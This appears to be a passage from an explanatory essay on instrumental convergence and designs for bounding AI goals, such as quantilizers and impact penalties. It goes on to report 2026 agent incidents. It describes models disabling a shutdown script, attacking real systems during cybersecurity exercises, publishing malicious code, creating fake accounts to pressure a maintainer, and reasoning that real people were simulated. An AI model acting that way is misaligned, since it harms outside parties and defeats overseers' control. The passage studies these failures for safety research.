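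Arbital's entry also explains why a planner needn't check every small step against its final goal. If the options are only different ways of laying rails, most of them make no difference to its higher goals. But if they include building a second superintelligence whose only goal is to lay rails, the planner has to consider the distant consequences, because that machine could use up the matter needed for paperclips. Designers can't avoid this problem by giving each part of a system its own unconditional aim. The entry notes that good chess programs don't contain one part that protects the queen whatever happens and another that tries to control the centre.

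### Goals without a final goal

Wentworth and Lorell also suggest, more ambitiously, extending the constraints to everyone's subgoals. If most people in the restaurant need plates, counters and money, a chef who never makes these harder to get will stay out of most people's way, whatever they want. So perhaps an AI could do without a final goal, as long as it avoided interfering with the subgoals that agents generally have.

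Even if an AI did this perfectly, it would protect only what many people need. A pastry chef may have spent ten years looking after a jar of sourdough starter that nobody else wants. An AI that kept plates, counters and money available could still throw the jar away.

One reader of the proposal pictured goals as points, with an arrow from each goal to any goal it serves. A final goal has no arrow leading out. In a finite diagram without final goals, the arrows must form loops, so that an agent does A for the sake of B and B for the sake of A. The reader was unsure whether the idea had merit and doubted that people lack final goals. A game player may kill monsters to gain experience and gain experience to get better at killing monsters, but a basic desire for achievement probably underlies both. However, designers might be able to remove an artificial mind's final goals or link them back to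 other goals.

A loop avoids the endless chain that Aristotle thought would make desire empty, but it has the same fault. If killing monsters is worthwhile only for the experience points, and the experience points only for killing monsters, neither gives the player a reason to start. Once she has started, nothing in the loop determines when she should stop.

Wentworth and Lorell's AI doesn't have to be circular, though. If it leaves people their plates and money for no further reason, then leaving people the means to their ends is its final goal. That would be an unusual goal, and possibly a good one, but the AI's safety would come from what the goal is, not from the absence of a final goal. Designers would still have to say exactly what counts as interfering, which Wentworth and Lorell leave as a research problem. They suggest training a system alongside many copies of itself, or other systems,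 on shared goals and seeing what happens.

### Resources for almost any goal

Plates and money are useful to almost everyone, and in 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a similar point about AI. He argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, and his list of widely useful subgoals also includes better technology and keeping one's goals unchanged. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* quotes Bostrom as saying that even a machine that only calculates digits of pi would, in many situations, have reason to acquire "an unlimited amount of physical resources".

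Wentworth and Lorell's chef leaves the counter free because every chef needs one. Bostrom's machine would take it for the same reason, but to serve its own goal rather than the other chefs'. A machine that shared their goal should put the counter to its best use, but one with a different goal has more reason to take the counter the more useful it is.

"Unlimited" describes an amount, and whether it is accurate depends on the goal. Suppose a machine has three days to make paperclips. It can make one a day by hand, or it can spend the first day building equipment that will then make ten a day.

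| Goal | Working by hand | Building equipment first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | 3 | 20 | Build |
| At least three paperclips by the end | Succeeds | Succeeds | Either |
| One paperclip as soon as possible | Day 1 | Day 2 | Work by hand |

The first goal is open-ended. With a longer deadline, it would be worth building a second and a third set of equipment before making much use of the first set. The other two goals are threshold ends. The equipment makes no difference to one of them and hinders the other, because the machine would be late.

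This result assumes that nothing can go wrong. If the paperclips might break, even a machine whose goal is only three has some use for spares, just as the baker could always gain a little by checking her cake once more. But a threshold end still gives much less reason to acquire resources than an open-ended one does.

### Choosing desires at random

Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, tests the thesis with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and asks what we could predict about her choices if we knew nothing about her desires. He gives each way the world could turn out a number for how well it satisfies her, and chooses the numbers at random. He makes three assumptions about them:

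- we expect every outcome to satisfy her equally well,
- each number is as likely to be a certain distance above that expected level as the same distance below it, and
- learning how much she likes one outcome tells us nothing about how much she likes another.

Gallow proves that Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two options. This is because each possible Sia has an opposite, whose liking for each outcome differs from the expected level by the same amount in the other direction. The opposite is equally likely to exist and ranks the two options the other way round. So if Sia can only acquire resources or leave them alone, she is equally likely to prefer either.

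When there are more than two options, or when one choice leads to another, Gallow does find some biases. The first is towards options that leave less to chance. Suppose one option has a certain outcome and two others each have two equally likely outcomes, all different. If we draw the value of each outcome at random from the same bell curve, the certain option is best about 37 per cent of the time, and each of the others about 32 per cent. A gamble's value is the average of two random numbers, which is usually less extreme than a single one, so a gamble is less likely to be either the best or the worst option.

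The second bias is towards keeping her desires. In a simple case, Sia can keep them and then choose between A and B, or change them, after which she will certainly choose B. She compares the outcome of changing with the better of the two outcomes she could have by keeping her desires. If all three are equally likely to be the best, she keeps her desires two times in three. (This is a prediction about randomly chosen desires, so it is compatible with the view of Southan and colleagues that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.)

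The third bias is towards choices that lead to more choices. If Sia can either take a particular prize today or wait and choose among nine others, she will usually wait, because today's prize is the best of the ten only one time in ten.

The third bias differs from a desire to survive. Gallow imagines an agent who can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her but gives her the same choice again if she lives. The third bias makes her more likely to play because roulette can lead to more choices.

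Gallow doesn't derive a general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. He also points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. He concludes that the thesis contains some truth but gives at best weak support to Bostrom's fear that superintelligent machines would lead to catastrophe by default.

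A reader of Gallow's draft described a world in which Sia has a million steps to act and can use early ones to get better technology or more resources, which give her more control later. The reader expected this to be worthwhile for most random desires. Gallow replied that two of the biases he describes conflict here. If better technology gives Sia more choices, more plans begin with getting it, but those plans may also leave more to chance. He had no idea which bias would be stronger.

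The reader answered that the proof about pairs of options doesn't settle the important question. Random desires are as likely to favour a plan of a million small changes to the world as one that begins by improving technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. But the thesis claims that most of the *best* plans begin by improving technology, and that could still be true.

The reader also suggested removing both biases by making every result certain and giving Sia the same number of actions whichever way she starts. The reader thought that being able to make larger changes would still be an obvious advantage, though this depended a little on how we choose her desires. It depends on that a great deal. On Gallow's assumptions, Sia is as likely to prefer three paperclips to 20 as 20 to three, so being able to make 20 instead of three is no advantage in itself. But if she wants as many of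 something as possible, better equipment helps her, whatever that something is. Many goals that people might give a machine, such as more sales or faster deliveries, are of this kind. Gallow's proof assumes we know nothing about the agent's goals, but a designer usually knows something about them.

### More resources than what?

Sharadin raises a different problem. According to the thesis, acquiring resources *promotes* almost any goal, so we need to know what promoting a goal is. A natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but we then need an alternative to compare the action with. Suppose we compare each action with doing nothing, and a job applicant will be hired if and only if he does nothing. Doing nothing guarantees him the job, yet on this comparison it can't promote his goal, because it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.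 Bedke met similar difficulties and chose to compare each action with the worst available one.

Sharadin's solution is to compare actions in pairs, so that an action promotes a goal only *rather than* some other action. A frightening claim can become harmless once we fill in the comparison. Whatever Brett wants, he probably has a reason to cook and eat people rather than to cook and eat poison, but we needn't be afraid of him unless those are likely to be his only options.

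The same goes for resources.

| Claim about almost any goal | Is it true? | Would it be dangerous if true? |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme resources promote it, rather than none | Probably | Only if the agent has no option in between |
| Extreme resources promote it, rather than moderate ones | No | Yes |

Sharadin rejects the second claim because many goals can be achieved with few resources. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop right now is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and a person who wants to be middle class would fail by becoming too rich. The thesis was supposed to hold whatever the agent's goals are, so it can't be defended by assuming that a superintelligent agent's goals would mostly need extreme resources.

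Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world fit the goal better. If someone wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, the world fits that goal better when she has counted 99 per cent of the grains than when she has counted half. Sharadin argues that this view doesn't support the thesis either.

The argument about pairs works well against the claim that almost *every* goal calls for extreme resources. It doesn't help with an open-ended goal, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, for which a million computers are better than ten. It is also weaker for threshold ends than the gum example makes it seem. The buyer wants gum right now, so he has no time to use a fortune. Someone who wants to be sure of having gum every day for fifty years might be slightly safer with a million dollars than with a thousand. Sharadin thinks that reasons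 to acquire extreme resources, if there are any, are usually extremely weak. In a person, almost any other concern would outweigh them. But an agent that cared only about its gum would have no other concerns, so it would have reason to stop only if acquiring more began to put the gum at risk.

### What an end makes necessary

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, explains convergence with Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity. Something is hypothetically necessary if an end requires it. Bricks and beams, for example, are necessary only if there is to be a house. A bed has to be stable and roughly level because people want to sleep on it, not because of anything in the nature of wood.

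Fourie treats AI systems as artefacts whose ends, like a bed's, come from the people who make and use them. If developers train a system to plan far ahead and then use it where resources are scarce, it may need to acquire resources to achieve the end they gave it, even though nobody told it to. Other unwanted behaviour may arise by accident, when a user's request combines with a system's abilities in a way no designer foresaw. Aristotle's example of such an accident is a man who goes to the market for another purpose and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Fourie concludes that people should expect instrumental goals and keep them within acceptable bounds, rather than treat them as faults that engineers can remove one by one.

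Hypothetical necessity supports a more modest thesis than Bostrom's. A house needs a certain number of bricks, and extra bricks aren't necessary. Most means aren't necessary either, since there is usually another way to reach the end. Hypothetical necessity can explain why a system acquires *some* resources, but to explain why it would keep acquiring them, we have to add that its goal is open-ended or that it can never be sure of success.

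Fourie suggests, among other things, shortening how far ahead a system plans. This would work on the paperclip machine, because if it counts only the paperclips it makes today, it has no reason to spend the day building equipment. But the protection that Wentworth and Lorell hoped for also comes from planning ahead. A chef who thinks only about tonight's orders has less reason to grab counters for next week, but also no reason to leave any eggs for tomorrow.

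## Designing limits into an artificial agent, and what current agents do

One way to make a machine do enough and then stop is to shorten how far ahead it plans. Researchers proposed several other ways between about 2010 and 2020, mostly for agents that choose actions by calculating a score. Today's language-model agents usually have no such score for a designer to edit, though people have found new uses for some of the older designs.

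### Capping the score

Suppose the owner of a paperclip machine wants 100 paperclips. If the machine's score is simply the number of paperclips, *n*, more is always better. The designer can cap the score instead:

*U* = min(*n*, 100)

The 101st paperclip then adds nothing, so the machine has a threshold end. But this limits the amount only if the machine can be certain of reaching 100. Suppose it ends up with 90 whenever something goes wrong.

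| Plan | Chance of 100 paperclips | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Run the machine | 0.99 | 99.9 |
| Run it and count the results | 0.999 | 99.99 |
| Also build a factory to make spares | 0.99999 | 99.9999 |

A maximiser builds the factory because, like the baker who kept checking her cake, it can't be certain that it has reached its goal. Bostrom raised this objection in *Superintelligence* (2014) with the example of a machine that has to make a million paperclips and keeps recounting them.

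The cap still helps because it leaves the machine little to gain. A penalty of 0.01 points would be enough to stop it from building the factory, whereas without the cap the factory might gain it millions of points. But the designer has to set a penalty for every resource the machine might use. If she penalizes steel and forgets electricity, the machine will take every precaution that uses electricity but no steel.

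Once the machine is certain it has made 100 paperclips, a cap gives it no reason to avoid making more. A designer can fix this by scoring the distance from the target, −|*n* − 100|, so that extra paperclips lower the machine's score. The machine will then avoid making too many, but it will still have an incentive to keep counting.

### Accepting any plan that is good enough

Maximising itself may be the problem, and one alternative is an expected-utility satisficer, which chooses any plan whose expected score reaches a threshold. When people satisfice, they usually do it to save effort, but here the purpose is to keep the machine from going to extremes.

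Accepting any plan whose expected score reaches a threshold doesn't work very well. Suppose the score is the number of paperclips and the threshold is 95. Running the machine has an expected score of 99.9, and building a factory has an expected score of one million. Both plans pass, and the rule gives no reason to choose one over the other, because it sets a minimum score without limiting how extreme a plan may be. Capping the score at 100 doesn't help, because the factory still passes with 99.9999.

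In 2011 the researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that a satisficer, an agent that aims only to reach a set threshold, might turn itself into a maximiser. If its goal is to make at least 100 paperclips, a program that makes as many as possible easily meets that goal, and may be simpler to write than a careful plan for making 100.

A satisficer stops at the first acceptable option it finds, so what it does depends on the order in which it considers its options. A person who needs paperclips thinks of the stationery shop long before she thinks of taking over a steelworks, so she stops at a harmless plan. A program that searches all possible plans in an arbitrary order may reach a harmful one first.

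### Quantilizers

In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a design with this protection built in, called a quantilizer. It starts from a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as what human workers would do. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks one at random according to their original relative probabilities. If *q* is 0.1, it picks from the best 10% of what the workers would do.

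Let *p*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the trusted distribution, and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding the rest of the distribution can make an action at most 1/*q* times as likely, so *Q*(*a*) ≤ *p*(*a*)/*q*. For any cost *c*(*a*) that is never negative, it follows that

Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *p*(*a*) *c*(*a*).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the expected harm of an action drawn from the trusted distribution. The designers don't have to know what the harms are, so the bound covers broken vases, stolen cocoa and harms nobody has thought of.

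Suppose the workers are equally likely to use any of 1,000 plans. Of these, 999 are harmless, and their expected output rises in even steps from 0.1 to 99.9 paperclips. The remaining plan makes far more paperclips than any of the others but does damage rated at 1,000.

| *q* | Plans in the draw | Chance of the harmful plan | Expected cost | Average output of the harmless plans in the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
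| 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.01 | 10 | 95 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 99.5 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | – |

Lowering *q* from 1 to 0.1 nearly doubles the ordinary output. Lowering it further to 0.01 adds only 4.5 paperclips and again makes the harm ten times as likely. The last row describes a maximiser.

A quantilizer limits how it pursues a goal as well as how far, but the limit on how it acts comes from the workers. They seldom steal, because they care about things other than paperclips. The machine's behavior reflects those concerns, though it doesn't have them itself.

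The bound is only as good as the distribution, because the quantilizer may multiply even a small chance that the workers would cause a catastrophe. A machine that makes ten separate choices with *q* = 0.1 could also make some sequences of actions 10¹⁰ times as likely as they were among the workers, so the original bound holds only if the machine chooses a whole plan at once. The quantilizer may also fail at tasks that people hardly ever manage, because even the top tenth of their attempts may be mostly failures.

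Language-model developers now use a close relative of this design called best-of-*n* sampling, in which a program draws *n* answers from a model and keeps the one that scores highest. An answer's chance of appearing among *n* draws is at most *n* times its chance in a single draw, so the expected harm is at most *n* times that of a single draw, just as for a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*n*. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed that as *n* grows, the quality of the chosen answers first rises and then falls, because the highest scores increasingly go to answers that benefit from mistakes in the scoring. In 2025 Audrey Huang and colleagues proved that this decline happens for large *n* and gave a more cautious sampling method whose performance does not get worse as *n* grows.

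Michael Cohen and colleagues argued in 2024 that a program trained to predict what people would do must give some probability to actions that don't appear in its data, since the data can't rule them out. They were discussing agents that are penalized for departing from such predictions, but a quantilizer that used the predictions as its trusted distribution would have a similar weakness.

### Charging for side effects

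Impact penalties have this general form:

new reward = task reward − λ × impact

The number λ sets how much impact matters. The difficulty is to define impact without listing everything the agent ought to leave alone.

In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, which penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would otherwise have been:

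impact = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(*R*(*s*′, *x*) − *R*(*s*, *x*), 0)

Here *s* is the present state, *s*′ is a baseline state, and the sum runs over every state *x* in the set *S*. *R*(*s*, *x*) is how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. It is 0 if the agent can't get there, and otherwise falls as the number of steps needed grows.

Suppose a robot fetching cocoa can walk through the hall or dash through it, breaking the neighbour's bicycle beyond repair. The bicycle is either whole or broken, the lamp is either on or off, nothing else varies, and *R* is 1 for any state the robot can reach. If the robot walks, it can reach all four states. If it dashes, it can no longer reach the two in which the bicycle is whole, so the impact is 2/4, or 0.5. Switching the lamp on has no impact, because the robot can switch it off again. The designer needs no rule about bicycles, but the description of the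 world has to include them.

Suppose the time saved by dashing is worth 2 points to the robot. If λ is 5, the penalty is 2.5 and the robot walks. If λ is 3, the penalty is 1.5 and it dashes. So the penalty does not protect the bicycle when the goal is important enough to outweigh it.

The choice of baseline matters too. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for changes that other people make, so it has a reason to prevent them. In one of Krakovna's examples, an agent stops someone from eating sushi because eating it is irreversible. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the agent may undo its own good work. An agent rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, where it would have smashed, can collect the reward and then put the vase back.

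Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids this. But suppose the robot opens the front door on its way out, and the wind will blow over a vase unless the robot closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the robot does nothing, so this baseline gives the robot no reason to close it. The robot must take the vase into account when it decides to open the door, which requires predicting the delayed effects of every step.

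*Attainable utility preservation*, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli introduced in 2019, looks at what the agent could achieve instead of which states it could reach. It gives the agent some auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue them:

new reward = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)

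*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent could do on auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a*, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose getting cocoa is worth 1 point, λ is 1, and there are three auxiliary goals.

| Action | *Q₁*, *Q₂*, *Q₃* | Total change | Penalty | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy one tin | 10, 9, 11 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Take over the shop | 20, 25, 18 | 33 | 1.1 | −0.1 |

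Because the formula uses absolute values, it penalizes the robot for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. This is meant to counter instrumental convergence. A shop would help with almost any goal, so taking it over changes almost every *Q*. Relative reachability counts only losses and would not penalize the extra power.

In 2020 Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried the method in SafeLife, a set of grid worlds in which simple patterns grow and die. With a single random auxiliary goal, agents still did their tasks and avoided many side effects. However, the formula measures only the agent's own abilities. Armstrong showed that an agent might keep its own abilities the same while building a second machine to act without restraint, so that the penalty misses most of what happens.

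The idea has since become one part of larger designs. In 2025 Aran Nayebi proposed an agent with five scores in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping its off switch usable, being truthful, having low impact (using a version of attainable utility preservation), and a capped reward for its task. No amount of task reward can make up for a loss on any of the other four.

*Strict priority* answers an objection in *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026), which argues that optimising systems treat values that ought to be absolute constraints as "tradeable weights", as the robot with λ = 3 does with the bicycle. But if nearly every action has some tiny effect on a higher score, the task will seldom determine which action the system chooses.

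### Too much of a quantity

Most of a language-model agent's limits come from developers, who train it to behave acceptably; users, who tell it in words what to do; and the surrounding software, which restricts what it can reach. People have to test such an agent to find out whether it stops once it has done enough.

In 2025, Roland Pihlakas and colleagues tested models on BioBlue, a set of simple, long-running text tasks. A model might have to harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it, keep one or more quantities near a target, as a body does with its temperature, or balance several goals that each bring diminishing returns. At each step, the model receives the current levels and chooses an action.

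The models often began well, then ignored the target and pushed a quantity ever higher, or pursued one goal and neglected the others. Some runs went well to the end, but a model that had started to maximise usually didn't recover. Suppose, for example, that the target is 20, the level falls by 2 at each step, and the model has been adding 2 to keep it there. If the model begins to add 4, the level will reach 40 after ten steps, and the model's score will be as bad as if it had let the level fall to zero.

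This overshoot crosses the limit of amount, and the goal can't explain it, since every unit above 20 counts as a loss. Pihlakas and colleagues think the models are biased towards pursuing a single goal without limit, whatever their instructions. A model may instead be continuing a pattern from its own earlier answers, so that one increase leads to the next. Either way, adding a target to the instructions doesn't have the same effect as adding it to a maximiser's score.

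*SimulCost* (2026) tests a similar case in scientific work. Language models choose settings for physics simulations, which need to be accurate but take more computation at finer settings. Experts who read the models' reasoning found that some reached an adequate result early but kept looking for the best one, although their instructions said that every attempt added to the computation used. Other models chose far finer settings than the result required. Again the models exceeded an amount by treating a threshold end as an open-ended one. But the experts also found the opposite mistake, in which a model stopped at the first adequate result and missed a way to get it with less computation. The models seem to have trouble judging how much is enough, rather than a general tendency to do too much.

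Foster (2026) lists runaway resource consumption among the recurring failures of agents in use in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*. An operating system can cap how much memory or time a program gets, but the cap doesn't depend on what the program is trying to do or how much that is worth. An agent that reaches such a cap stops because no more is available, whether or not its goal would justify using more.

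### Carrying on after the order to stop

In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research tested whether models would accept a limit on how long they worked. It gave them a series of easy mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. Some models rewrote or disabled the shutdown program so that they could finish, even when told not to interfere. In some versions of the test, they did so up to 97 per cent of the time.

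The task gives the models a reason to resist shutdown, because they can't solve the remaining problems on a computer that is off. The limit they crossed came from the user, not from the mathematics. But they may also have misunderstood which instruction took priority. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind added a statement that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, the models they tested complied. Palisade later found that explicit instructions did not stop every model from resisting. Ambiguity therefore explains some of the resistance, and the rest can be explained without a separate desire to survive.

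### Unrequested changes at work

Even in routine office work, an agent can do more than its user wanted. OpenAI counts unauthorised transactions, loss of data and excessive access as misaligned actions in such settings. In a workplace test of its model GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI looked for unintended results such as sharing a dashboard too widely or deleting data. GPT-6 Astra produced 89 per cent fewer of them than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.7 per cent fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Asking for confirmation and having another program review the actions further reduced the number of unintended results.

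These mistakes cross different limits. If a user wants three colleagues to see a dashboard and the agent opens it to the whole company, the agent has crossed the limit of amount. The goal is met because the three can see the dashboard, but the goal does not explain the extra access, just as baking one cake does not explain 499 spare tins. An agent that deletes data to make room for a report crosses the limit of manner. The goal does explain this deletion, because it helps to produce the report. If the deletion was an accident, carelessness explains it instead.

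### The incidents of 2026

The most serious cases come from cybersecurity exercises. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a piece of secret data, the flag. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during such exercises. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a setup error had given it to them. None of the instructions specified which systems the exercise covered. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

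All four incidents crossed the limit of manner, but for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. The model knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A mistaken belief about the task, which the model had barely tried to check, therefore explains much of its behaviour.

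Claude Mythos 5's conduct is harder to excuse. It published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was simulated, despite strong evidence against this. In reruns, clearer evidence made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did until the evidence was unmistakable. An internal research model stopped as soon as it identified its target as real, although it carried on in most reruns.

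The fourth incident also concerns duration. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but the exercise gave it no way to stop, and it then broke into other people's systems. Anthropic has studied this case less closely, but the model's goal is a poor explanation for its attempt to abandon that goal.

Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. It attributed the behaviour to "recklessness", meaning a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm, and to reasoning biased towards whatever justified continuing.

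The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in July 2026. It had deliberately given models internet access, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that in the worst of these, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No real-world harm resulted. AISI had also set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and it told Cyber Daily that this had pushed the models towards more transgressive methods.

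A task with no permitted solution tests when a model stops pursuing an end, as well as how it pursues it. If the end were to get the flag by permitted means, the model should have given up once those means ran out, much as Raz gives up buying a ticket when no planes are flying. A model whose end was to get the flag by any means would still have had something to try.

### What happens when the permitted methods fail

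In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the AISI incident was isolated. They put eight models into 100 simulated exercises, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts, and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone uninvolved in the exercise. They also read the models' reasoning to see why they held back when they did.

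| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
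| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score for different reasons. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside the task, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might have attacked.

The rates also vary widely between tests. In Anthropic's replication, where the only solution lay outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30 per cent. The figure for GPT-6 Astra in the AISI exercises is especially uncertain, because in 89 per cent of runs its output stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. It may have treated the attacks as harmless for that reason, though they were still outside its instructions.

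Järviniemi and colleagues then studied the original incident more closely in simulation. Software for long tasks condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and they edited the one Mythos 5 would have had just before the attack, adding facts that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue. With about four additions, the model would usually say, if asked, that an attack was harmful and out of scope. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

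Pursuit of the goal partly explains this, since the flag was still missing, the permitted methods had failed, and the attack might have worked. Anthropic also found places where Mythos 5 noted that its next step would succeed whether or not the environment was real, which is how an agent would reason if it cared only about the flag.

But an agent like that would not need excuses. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, all supporting the conclusion that he was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer must himself be an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and tentatively suggest that it results from training that rewards finishing tasks.

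If that is right, the model had learned a limit from outside its task, roughly that it shouldn't harm real people, but concluded that the limit didn't apply because no real people were involved. A robot with an impact penalty, by contrast, counts the broken bicycle as a harm and decides that saving time is worth it. Mythos 5 more often left the harm out of the calculation, and increasing the penalty for a harm has no effect if the agent concludes that there is no harm. However, the evidence comes largely from what models write, which may not reflect what drives their behavior.

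Later Claude models did much better in the AISI exercises, and Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning. But the later models suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their alignment, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2 per cent of runs. Claude Opus 5.5 may have stayed within its task because it cared about the people outside the task, or because it suspected that someone was checking.
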